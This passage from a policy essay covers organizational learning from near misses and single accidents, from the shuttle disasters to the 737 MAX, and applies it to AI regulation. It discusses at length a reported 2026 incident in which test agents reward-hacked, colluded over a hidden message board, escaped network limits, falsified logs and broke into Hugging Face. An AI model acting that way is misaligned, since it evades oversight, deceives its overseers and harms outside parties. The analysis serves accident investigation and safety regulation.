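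Most of this evidence comes from people reading about imaginary situations, where a bad choice has little consequence for them, and real behaviour can differ. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina, many of whom evacuated before Hurricane Bertha in 1996. The hurricane struck North Carolina instead. These unnecessary evacuations played only a minor part in people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. The experiments are good evidence that a harmless near miss can make people feel safer, but weaker evidence about how much this changes what they do.

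### How an organization gets used to warnings

A single near miss may make an organization slightly too confident, but a long series of them can change what it considers normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this change the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. Each time, the shuttle had come back safely, and they came to treat a little more damage as acceptable. Vaughan writes, in a passage quoted in Literary Hub's *How we prepare for the worst case scenario or fail to*, that the limits of acceptable behaviour widened, "incorporating incident after aberrant incident".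 In her account, each decision looked reasonable given the one before, so nobody had to break the rules or decide to gamble with the crew's lives.

NASA repeated the pattern with the insulating foam on the shuttle's large fuel tank, which often shed pieces during launch. The original specifications did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but after many safe landings, managers came to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece hit one of the boosters on an Atlantis flight, and NASA kept flying. In January 2003, a piece from the same part of the tank punched a hole in Columbia's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven people on board.

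The accident board later found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with usable pictures. By the rule of three, 60 flights that lose foam without a disaster rule out only a chance of disaster above about 5 percent per flight, and even 5 percent is a terrible risk for a crewed spacecraft. Investigators knew of only six earlier flights that had lost foam from the same part of the tank as the piece that destroyed Columbia, and six safe flights rule out only a chance above about 39 percent.

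Airline pilots can drift in the same way. On March 5, 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 ran off the end of a runway at Burbank, California, crashed through a blast fence and stopped near a petrol station. According to *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, from Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, the pilots had used a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk". The approach had worked before, even though this runway is short for a Boeing 737. Investigators thought a longer runway would probably have prevented the accident, so pilots could have made the same landing many times on longer runways without learning that it was risky.

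These organizations believed they were learning from experience. Levitt and March call it "superstitious learning" when people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misunderstood how their actions affect the results. This is especially likely when nearly everything succeeds. An organization then attributes its success to whatever it happened to do early on, and stops trying alternatives that might have been better.

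AI regulators could easily learn superstitiously. Suppose one state requires long safety documents and another requires a yearly inspection, and neither rule has any effect. If each state averages 0.05 disasters a year, it has a 78 percent chance of going five years without one. Officials in both states may conclude that their own rule works and cite the years without a disaster as evidence.

A disaster might not correct them. Levitt and March point out that a policy's supporters tend to see its failure as a sign that nobody pursued it vigorously enough, while its opponents see the same failure as a sign that the policy was wrong.

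### Whether organizations improve after near misses

Organizations have much more at stake than participants in an experiment, and some employ people to study near misses full time. US airlines are probably the best example. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied the safety records of airlines from 1990 to 2007 (64 airlines, according to a press summary on Newswise). They compared each airline with itself in other years, so lasting differences between airlines, such as a better safety culture, could not produce the result.

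Airlines became safer after their own accidents, accidents at other airlines, and near misses with obvious danger, but not after near misses without clear warnings of danger. According to the Georgetown account, airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognized category that they knew had caused accidents before. In The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), Madsen says that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but that the ones they consider benign "might be slipping through the cracks".

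This is a problem for AI regulation because there have been almost no severe AI failures, so hardly any type of near miss can be linked to a known accident. If AI companies learn as airlines do, they will learn well from the kinds of failure that have already hurt people and poorly from the others.

An earlier study suggests that the variety of an airline's failures matters too. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, examined 1,346 accidents and serious incidents at 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 types and measured their variety as

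variety = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of causes that belong to one type. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64. One with a mechanical cause, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer of them afterwards. The average was about 4.1 per 100,000 departures. The rate was about 0.9 lower when causes within each event were one standard deviation more varied, and about 1.7 lower when causes across an airline's events were one standard deviation more varied. Variety across events mainly benefited airlines with simple fleets. Airlines with many types of aircraft seemed to learn more from the rest of the industry.

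An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how variety might help. In one year, a pilot at the airline took off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to put covers back on two engines. Because the two accidents were so different, the airline looked for a common cause instead of blaming the pilot for one and the mechanics for the other. It found that its culture of on-time departures had rushed both the pilot and the mechanics.

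Airlines learned much less from simple repetition. More events with a particular cause did not generally lead to fewer events with that cause later. The exception was events with only one cause, which suggests that airlines can fix a simple problem if they see it often enough.

Evidence from other industries is broadly similar. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious Learning from the Failures and Near-Failures of Others*, found that US commercial banks improved their chances of survival by learning from other banks' failures and near failures. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organizations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

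All four studies find that organizations can learn when something goes visibly wrong. Their results conflict more over minor events. Banks learned from near failures, while airlines learned only from some near misses. This difference may be partly a matter of definition, since a bank that almost collapses is in obvious trouble, so its near failure is more like a frightening near miss than a benign one. Haunschild and Sullivan found some learning from incidents in general but did not separate frightening incidents from the rest, so one kind could account for the whole effect.

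The findings on severity also conflict. Madsen and Desai found that rocket organizations learned more from larger failures. In Haunschild and Sullivan's data, airlines with more severe recent events went on to have more accidents and incidents. That could be because weak airlines had both worse accidents and more of them, rather than because airlines learned less from severe events.

None of these studies is an experiment, and improvement after a failure can be due to luck. An airline that has an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even if it changes nothing. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that this can't explain why repetition helped only with single-cause events. That is reasonable, but luck could still explain other results. Their incident counts also depend on what airlines reported. There is fairly strong evidence that organizations learn from obvious failures, and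 weaker evidence, consistent with the experiments, that they neglect harmless-looking ones.

### Recording what could have happened

If people judge an event by its result, one remedy is to classify it before discussing the result. A company's report could first describe what happened before the outcome was settled, then the worst outcome that was realistic at that point, and only then the actual damage. Two identical failures would then get the same classification, even if only one of them hurt somebody.

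However, people often misclassify near misses. In a hospital survey, *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, only 33 percent of nurses correctly recognized a near miss, while 42 percent called it a hazard and most of the others thought it was an adverse event or something more serious. AI companies have less practice and vaguer definitions, so official guidance should include worked examples.

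An analyst can also imagine a way for almost any error, even a chatbot's spelling mistake, to lead to catastrophe. One way to limit this is to let the analyst change only one circumstance at a time. At Davis-Besse, that would be the reactor's low power level. This rule makes classifications more consistent, but it will miss disasters that require two unlikely changes at once.

According to Design World, research by Madsen found that people at NASA recognized more near misses when they felt their project was important and when their leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency. A company under pressure to release a model may therefore recognize fewer near misses, even if it hides none.

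### Crediting the right safeguard

A near-miss report should also record which safeguard prevented the harm, or that it was luck. To judge whether a rule works, an official needs this information more than almost anything else in the report.

Suppose that a rule requires companies to have an automatic system that shuts down misbehaving AI agents. If the rule works, the system stops 90 percent of dangerous events. If it does nothing, other protections that companies would have had anyway stop 50 percent. As before, half of the events that get past these protections do no harm, by luck. An official who starts out undecided should draw very different conclusions depending on what the report contains:

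| What the official learns about one event | Likelihood ratio | New belief that the rule works, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The protections stopped it | 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 | 64% |
| The protections failed and luck prevented harm | 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 | 17% |
| Nobody got hurt | 0.95 ÷ 0.75 = 1.27 | 56% |

A lucky escape is strong evidence against the rule, but if the report records only that nobody got hurt, the official will count it as weak evidence in favour. In the running example, when the official has full information, one event that the protections stopped is stronger evidence for the rule than 20 quiet jurisdiction-years.

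Safeguards and luck can be hard to tell apart. The pilots who made slam-dunk landings on long runways might have credited their own skill, when the length of the runway had prevented an accident. A useful test is whether whatever prevented the accident would also stop the next ten events of this kind. A shutdown system that engineers test every week probably would. If an engineer happened to look at the right screen, the company was probably just lucky, although it may describe this as human oversight.

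Even good measurements may not settle the matter. The Georgetown account describes a month of data from four airports that track aircraft on the ground. No aircraft collided with each other on the taxiways, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision:

| Airport | Near collisions | Encounters between aircraft | Near collisions per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (JFK) | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
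| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most near collisions but a lower rate than Minneapolis or Memphis. (According to the Georgetown account, near collisions were 31 percent more frequent in Atlanta than in Minneapolis, but its own figures give a rate about 11 percent lower.) More importantly, the researchers ask whether a busy airport with many close encounters is dangerous or just good at moving aircraft close together. It's impossible to tell from the counts, so someone would have to examine individual encounters to see whether the controllers had planned them.

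### Asking outsiders to score a sample

The people who write a report usually know how the event ended, and they may have caused it. An official could therefore remove the outcomes from a random sample of a company's reports and ask outside experts to classify the events. If the experts rate many events as more serious than the company did, the official should trust the company's other classifications less.

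Outsiders can agree well if they have clear categories and some training. After practising on 50 reports, Haunschild and Sullivan's two coders scored 0.87 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they were sorting the causes of accidents that federal investigators had already described. Judging what an AI agent might have done next is harder, and even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the judgments were correct, because experts can share a mistaken view.

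A panel's judgment of a near miss can also depend on which experts sit on it. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, developed with 298 people, that measures a person's general tendency to read near misses as signs of vulnerability or resilience. Scores predicted how people responded to a near miss in a fictional disaster. A panel could therefore find a company careless mainly because the panel's members tend to see near misses as signs of vulnerability. Giving every panel a few of the same test cases would reveal such differences, but it wouldn't show which panel is right.

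Samples can also miss rare mistakes. If a company wrongly dismisses 10 percent of its events, a random sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one. If it wrongly dismisses 1 percent, the chance is only 26 percent, and that 1 percent might include the most important event of the year. The official has to draw the sample from everything the company's monitoring flagged, not just from the reports the company submitted.

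### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Around late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board inside the company's network and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), an Axios article on OpenAI's technical report.

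The staff may have had good reasons, since a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce strange activity and nobody had reported any harm by then. But this is also how deviance becomes normal. A team had already seen the message board without anything terrible happening, so a second sighting could seem less alarming, even though it should have shown that the first was not a fluke.

Classifying the alert by what could have happened would have made it look much more serious. The agents were good at hacking and had found a way around the limits on their movement, and other agents had already reached the internet. If one circumstance had been different, and an agent with internet access had found a weakness in another company's systems, the result would have been roughly what happened in July.

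It would be harder to say which safeguard had prevented harm up to then:

| Event | Safeguards that failed | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agents seen using the message board and the internet, about a month before the alert | Limits on communication and internet access | Unclear, possibly luck |
| Alert on June 27 | Limits on movement within the network | Unclear, since the security tool worked but staff let the test continue |
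| Break-in at Hugging Face | The test environment as a whole | Hugging Face's own security staff and systems |

Neither of the first two events gives much reason to trust OpenAI's safeguards. At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories before the company stopped them, so the official should credit Hugging Face's security for limiting the damage.

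OpenAI acknowledged that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but only with hindsight. That qualification is fair, because readers now know what followed the June alert, which makes the warning look clearer than it was. To judge the decision fairly, an outsider would need to see the alert among the others from those weeks, without knowing which one preceded a break-in. If hundreds of similar alerts led to nothing, letting the test continue was more understandable.

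But continuing the test could still have been the wrong choice. Suppose that pausing a test costs $100,000 and a break-in costs the people affected a total of $50 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 0.2 percent. Staff who correctly thought that an alert was probably harmless should still have paused the test unless they were almost certain it was harmless.

A company in OpenAI's position could also argue that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the same behaviour. If so, the break-in would be weaker evidence about the danger from those products. But the break-in did not test those safeguards, so the company's claim would be a prediction. The company could support it by running the same models behind the safeguards in a closed environment and letting outsiders check the results. Even if the safeguards worked, this would provide little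 evidence about the danger from internal testing, where the break-in began.

OpenAI's investigation also found that its training may have encouraged the agents' behaviour. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a program, but exploited a weakness to find the original and copied the answer. It received a positive reward because the training process graded only the result, much as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did when they rated the lucky manager.

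## Learning from a single event

OpenAI studied one break-in closely and learned that its training may have rewarded cheating, which no count of incidents would have revealed. *Experiencing the Improbable*, a paper on organizational learning, describes two views of rare events. Some researchers treat them as probabilities to estimate, usually from how often the event has happened, while others treat them as unusual chances to understand how something works. An official with one severe AI incident can do almost nothing with the first approach but may learn something from the second.

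March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, asked how organizations learn when "history is not generous with experience". A sample of one is a single event that an organization must learn from because it has no others like it. A sample of fewer than one consists of events that almost happened. Organizations can learn from such samples in two broad ways, by experiencing the event more richly or by simulating experience they haven't had.

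### More experience from one event

An organization can learn more from a single event by examining more aspects of it. The outcome of a decision may take years to appear, but the organization can immediately study how it made the decision, who objected, and what everyone expected to happen. These early lessons are biased in the policy's favor, because people who choose a policy tend to be too optimistic about it. Disappointing results could correct this bias, but they come late and are often ambiguous. A legislature may be pleased with an AI law when it passes and then wait decades for its results.

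An organization can learn more from a single event by collecting more interpretations of it. An engineer, a lawyer and a victim will notice different things about the same accident, and their disagreements show where the evidence is weak. The organization can also consider more preferences, because people partly discover what they want from what happens to them. A company might consider a hacking test successful because it measured a model's ability accurately. If the model then attacks a stranger, the company might realize that it cares more about strangers than about the measurement.

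Organizations can't study everything this closely, so they concentrate on critical incidents. March and colleagues give three reasons an event may seem critical: it changed the course of history, it changed what people believe, or it makes a powerful metaphor. The Hugging Face break-in had very little effect on the world beyond changing many people's beliefs about what AI agents would do unprompted. Events that make powerful metaphors are riskier to learn from, because a good story attracts attention whether or not the event is typical.

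Simulated experience comes in two forms. Near-histories are events that almost happened, such as a collision between two aircraft that narrowly missed each other. People can misread the near miss as proof of safety. Hypothetical histories are events that analysts construct by using what they know about the parts of a system to work out how else things could have gone. They treat the real history as one draw from many possible ones. Analysts can do this quantitatively, as in the NRC's precursor analysis, or with human players, as in a war game.

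March and colleagues describe what organizations do, and warn that these methods don't guarantee better performance or even survival. One problem is that an organization still has only one accident to learn from, however many ways it interprets it.

### Lessons that people share and lessons that are true

In the paper's terms, a lesson is reliable if people in the organization share it, state it publicly and keep to it. It is valid if it helps them understand, predict and control what happens. In everyday usage, people often call a lesson reliable when they mean that it is true.

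NASA's managers shared a stable belief that foam strikes were a maintenance problem. The belief was reliable in that sense, but it was wrong. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer who warned about the Davis-Besse event before the Three Mile Island accident had learned a valid lesson, but the lesson never became reliable because the company didn't pass it on to the plants.

Trying to agree on an explanation of an event can get in the way of finding the correct one, and vice versa. People stop looking for evidence against an explanation once they have settled on it, but if they keep proposing new ones, they never agree for long enough to act together. Officials need some agreement, since a law requires a majority and companies need stable rules. However, experts who agree can all be wrong, particularly if they all read the same report.

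### What regulators learned from the first 737 MAX crash

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX from the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had given the flight computer a wrong reading of the angle at which the wings met the air. MCAS, flight-control software that relied on this one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

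How much a regulator should learn from one crash depends on how much it knows about the cause. Suppose a fleet of aircraft has flown 500,000 hours. If the design is sound, the control system will destroy an aircraft once every billion hours, roughly the limit regulators set for catastrophic failures. If the design is flawed, the control system will destroy one every million hours. Either way, other causes destroy one aircraft every three million hours.

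| What the regulator knows | Chance if the design is sound | Chance if it is flawed | Likelihood ratio | New belief that it is flawed, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one aircraft crashed | 15% | 49% | 3.2 | 3% |
| The control system caused at least one crash | 0.05% | 39% | 787 | 89% |

Both rows have the same number of crashes, but the detail in the second rules out the innocent explanations. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) similarly recommends that the aviation industry, which now has few serious accidents to learn from, treat a unique event as a detailed story instead of a single data point.

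The FAA learned from the crash that the design had a flaw. On November 7 it ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual, and on December 3 it finished a risk analysis, according to FlightGlobal. Without a further fix, the analysts expected 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, or about one every three years. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee, says in Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer.

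The FAA kept this estimate private and let the aircraft fly. Aerospace America reports that Steve Dickson, who headed the agency by the time the estimate became public, defended the decision by saying the FAA had thought its November directive was sufficient.

By the FAA's numbers, keeping the 737 MAX in service was less reckless than it sounds. Only about 350 of the expected 4,800 aircraft were flying that winter, and Boeing was already working on new software. If the 15.4 accidents the FAA projected are spread evenly over the fleet's life, the chance of another crash in the 132 days after the first was about 1 percent.

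But the estimate depended on the analysts' assumption that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to the fault, which one crash could not confirm. The aircraft that crashed had developed the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew had landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. One of the two crews known to have faced the fault had therefore crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one failure in two was 2 percent.

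Two crews are a tiny sample, and a biased one, because a crew that dealt with the fault easily might never have come to the FAA's attention. Still, the analysts could have checked how the answer changed with less optimistic assumptions:

| Share of crews that fail to respond correctly | Fatal accidents over the fleet's life | Chance of another crash within 132 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 1% |
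| 10% | 154 | 9% |
| 50% | 770 | 36% |

These figures are rough because they scale the FAA's total in proportion to crew failures. Nobody would let a fleet have 770 crashes, but the relevant figures in December 2018 were those in the last column. A regulator that gave the lower rows even a modest chance of being right would have had a strong case for grounding the aircraft.

On March 10, 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157 people. The crew had switched off the electric motor that MCAS used to move the tail, as the procedure required. But at that speed they could not move the tail by hand, so they switched the motor back on. Boeing and the FAA had both concluded from the first crash that pilots could handle the fault if reminded of the procedure, and they had told every airline so. That lesson was reliable in the sense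 that it was widely shared, but it wasn't valid, because a crew that began the procedure still couldn't regain control of the plane.

Regulators then grounded the aircraft in this order:

| Date in March 2019 | Regulators | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | China, then Indonesia | China cited similarities between two crashes of new aircraft soon after takeoff |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, the UK and the EU, among others | Precaution, with the cause still unknown |
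| 13 | Canada | Satellite tracking showed that the two flights had moved in similar ways |
| 13, a few hours later | United States | Satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site |

A newspaper article cited by the House Transportation Committee (2020) described the US as the last major user of the plane after Canada's decision. The FAA had said on March 12 that it saw no basis for a grounding. It probably knew more about the danger than any other regulator, because it had the December analysis, but it wanted more proof that the crashes were connected. China grounded the plane after two similar crashes, without waiting for a cause. The order of the groundings therefore reflects more how much proof each regulator demanded than how much it had learned.

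An expert panel of the National Academies later reviewed the FAA's method and made 13 recommendations for improving it. According to The Columbian, the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel. That is a poor way to learn from a single event, because that analysis was the reason for the review.

### Running an inquiry

An official who has to judge a rule after one AI accident could borrow a procedure from accident investigation:

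1. **Reconstruct the sequence.** Write down what happened in order, and what each person knew at the time, before discussing blame.
2. **List the barriers.** For each step, record what should have stopped it, and whether that barrier failed, held or was missing.
3. **Test rules against the sequence.** Ask which existing or proposed rule would have broken it, and at which step. If a rule already covered the step, ask why it didn't work.
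4. **Change the history.** Vary one or two circumstances at a time and check whether each rule would still have helped.
5. **Repeat the work independently.** Give the same raw evidence to separate teams, and let them compare conclusions only when they have finished.

The third step can change the lesson. Before the MAX crashes, certification rules already required that no single failure have catastrophic results, so a new rule that no single faulty sensor may bring down an airliner would mostly have repeated them. Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as less severe than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would correct it within seconds. A rule requiring manufacturers to test such assumptions on ordinary crews would have addressed that mistake.

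The fourth step protects against rules that fit only one accident. Suppose investigators invent ten plausible variants of a break-in by AI agents. Banning the software that the agents exploited would have prevented the real break-in but perhaps only two of the variants, since the agents could have found a flaw in something else. Limiting what the agents' network can reach might prevent seven. These numbers depend on who invents the variants, so the teams in the fifth step should each invent their own.

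Separate teams do reach different conclusions, even when they have the same flight recorder data. Ethiopia's final report on the second MAX crash, published in 2022, attributed it to the MCAS software and traced the bad sensor reading to an electrical fault. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS played a central part but said the report neglected the crew's performance, and the Americans thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. Ethiopia's government owns the airline and Boeing is American, so both countries had a stake in the findings. The agreement on MCAS shows that the evidence on the software is firmer than the evidence on the sensor or the crew, though an official can't tell from the disagreement who is right about those two.

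### Rules written after a crisis

Investigators know how an event turned out, and this distorts their judgment of people who had to act without knowing. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them how each had turned out. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Hiding the outcome from some of an inquiry's experts would help, as it would with samples of company reports, but this is difficult when the accident has been widely reported.

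A rule can also be designed too narrowly around the last disaster. After hijackers seized four airliners on September 11, 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that nobody could force open from the cabin. The people who designed the rule had not considered a threat from inside the cockpit. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out and flew into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may still have been a good idea, since they deter hijackers.

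The law professor Roberta Romano thinks this kind of mistake is normal in financial regulation. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she examined the law Congress passed in July 2002, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The final bill passed the House 423 to 3 and the Senate 99 to 0. One provision banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, although most of the studies Romano reviewed had not found that such services made audits worse. Several provisions were older proposals that their supporters had been waiting to enact.

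In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), Romano describes this as a general pattern. Legislators act during a crisis, when they know least about what caused it. They adopt ready-made solutions, and the resulting law is hard to change.

Her critics dispute both the evidence and the remedy. Prentice and Spence (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, argue that she read the research selectively and that much of it supported the law. John Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argues that legislators who wait for calm will usually do nothing. In his view, investors are numerous and badly organized while banks lobby constantly, so a crisis may be the only time the public can win. He also argues that enforcement weakens after the crisis, as attention fades.

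Both sides could be right. Romano gives good reasons to expect mistakes in laws written during a crisis. But if Coffee is right about the politics, those reasons don't imply that waiting would lead to better laws. A proposal that predates the crisis may also be a good one, because whoever made it may have seen the problem coming.

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear, Krawiec and Wiener, eds., 2017) compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, and finds no single pattern. Some crises led to strict new rules, some to reorganized agencies and some to very little. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power, while France kept its reactors and added safety requirements. The two governments saw the same accident, so their different decisions must have come largely from what they already believed and wanted.

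*Perspective—Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* similarly finds that learning from a rare event depends above all on people's prior beliefs, and that people who think they have nothing to learn are unlikely to learn. It also lists wishful thinking and playing to audiences among common reactions, and both often occur at legislative hearings.

People with something to lose from an investigation will try to influence its findings. In an essay on air accident investigations, Galison points out that up to a billion dollars in liability coverage can depend on which causes an investigation names. An investigator can always trace the causes further back, from a broken part to the mechanic, the mechanic's manager or the regulator, and where the investigator stops determines who is blamed.

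### The inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in

By September 2026 several groups were examining the July break-in. Hugging Face published a 23-page account with contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). On August 26 OpenAI released its own technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. California's attorney general was also investigating, and members of Congress from both parties had sent OpenAI questions.

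The inquiries were not very independent, even though they look like the fifth step of the procedure. The fullest evidence about the agents came from OpenAI, and no outside group could make the company hand over more. If four reports rely on the same logs, their agreement shows that the lesson is reliable but is little evidence that it's valid. The logs are also worse evidence than data from a flight recorder, which the aircraft's systems can't rewrite, because OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of them.

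The outside investigation still added a lot. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes its finding that around 1,200 agents in separate test environments had worked together through a message board to cheat on their test. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Chance might explain one agent escaping, but it can't explain 700. Officials should still count this as one event, since the agents shared messages and presumably much of their training. Jackson and Ford were alarmed by the incident and even more by the limits of the investigation.

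People disagree about whether to blame the models or the managers. In a July 31 letter to OpenAI, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) expressed concern both that the models had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to overcome the controls and that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice in real time. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, focused on the managers. He gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026).

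Each account suits someone, though that does not make it wrong. OpenAI looks unlucky if nobody could have foreseen what the models did, while its competitors can say the problem is OpenAI's alone if its managers were careless. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley drew on recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. Hugging Face's chief executive called for the details of the hack to be released for others to study and for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

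The argument over blame is partly confused, because both causes were necessary. Had the agents not tried to cheat, or had staff stopped the test in June, the break-in would probably not have happened. An official who wants to write a rule should ask where a rule could have interrupted the sequence:

| Step | Possible rule | Would it have broken the sequence? |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded an agent for copying an answer | Outside review of how companies train agents | Perhaps, if reviewers checked how agents earned rewards |
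| A team saw the message board in late May | Duty to report near misses | Only if someone had acted on the report within about six weeks |
| Staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert | Duty to pause a hacking test when agents exceed their limits | Probably |
| Agents escaped through an unknown software flaw | Hacking tests only on networks with no connection to the internet | Almost certainly |
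| Agents attacked Hugging Face | State power to order an emergency shutdown | No, because OpenAI had not noticed the attack |

The last row matters because California's November recommendations include a shutdown power. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, so the shutdown power looks like one of Romano's off-the-shelf solutions. It could be useful in a slower emergency that somebody notices. But given the sequence of events, the July break-in is not evidence that legislators should adopt it.

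Considering how events could have gone differently helps distinguish the two most promising rules, a duty to pause and a requirement to test on an isolated network. If the security tool had missed the agents in June, a duty to pause would not have helped, but an isolated network would still have contained them. Isolation would also have worked if a less cautious team had run the test. However, engineers would have to copy everything the test needs onto the closed network, and isolation offers no protection from models already in public use.

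Agents from Anthropic and Meta also got into outside systems, which further weakens the explanation based on OpenAI's management. It's more likely that current agents tend to do this when a task rewards it and the controls are weak than that all three companies are badly managed. A rule for every frontier developer therefore makes more sense than a penalty for OpenAI alone.

### Who could investigate AI accidents

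Investigators have already examined one fatal accident with this mixture of causes. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The person supervising the car had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

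The NTSB can do this partly because of how Congress set it up. It can demand evidence, but it can't fine anyone or write rules, and courts can't admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits over damages. The transportation secretary has to answer its recommendations within 90 days. Manufacturers and airlines help gather facts because they know the equipment best, but the NTSB writes the analysis itself. This still gives companies some influence, and an agency investigating AI failures would depend on developers even more, since hardly anyone outside a frontier developer understands its systems.

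The existing candidates all lack something:

| Possible investigator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Independence and long experience | Authority limited to transport |
| METR, Redwood Research and similar groups | Knowledge of AI agents | No legal power to demand records |
| UK AI Security Institute | Technical staff within a government | No power over American companies |
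| State attorneys general | Power to demand records | Their job is to punish, so companies will say as little as possible |

The US government has tried something close to an AI accident board. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created by executive order in 2021 and modelled loosely on the NTSB, brought officials and industry experts together to study major hacks. In 2024 it reported that avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers into the email accounts of senior US officials. The board had no power to demand evidence, and some of its members worked for companies that competed with the ones it studied. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign. An AI board would be harder to dismiss if Congress created it by law.

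*Policy Shock* compares standing safety boards with commissions that governments appoint after a crisis. A commission can ask broad questions, including whether the regulator itself was at fault, but it has to hire staff and learn the subject while memories fade and companies delete logs. A standing board can start the same day and use the same methods each time, though it may get used to treating every accident as a technical problem. Speed seems more important for AI. OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts of the break-in within about three weeks, when a new commission would barely have been set up.

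Although severe AI failures are rare, a standing board could also investigate near misses. There were many in 2026, including the escape to GitHub, the hijacked German website and the false visa applications. A small board could investigate five or ten a year in depth, choosing some at random so that it doesn't study only those that made headlines. It could hire METR or similar groups for technical work and give them the legal access they lacked in August. Until Congress acts, California could require developers to preserve their logs after an incident, in storage that their agents can't alter, and to share them with an investigator who has no power to punish.

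## Testing the effects of a rule that can be seen early

An inquiry can show where a rule might have stopped a particular break-in, but not whether a rule already in force is changing anything. Most safety rules are meant to work in four steps: companies comply, complying changes what they do, those changes make safeguards work better, and better safeguards make disasters rarer. To find out whether a rule is having an effect, an official can test the first three steps. Compliance, company practice and safeguard performance are intermediate outcomes, meaning effects that an official can see before any disaster.

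SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Its links look like this:

| Link | What the law promises | How an official can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Developers publish frameworks and describe their risks truthfully | Read the documents and have outsiders check them against internal records |
| Practice | Developers take precautions they would otherwise have skipped | Compare precautions before and after the law |
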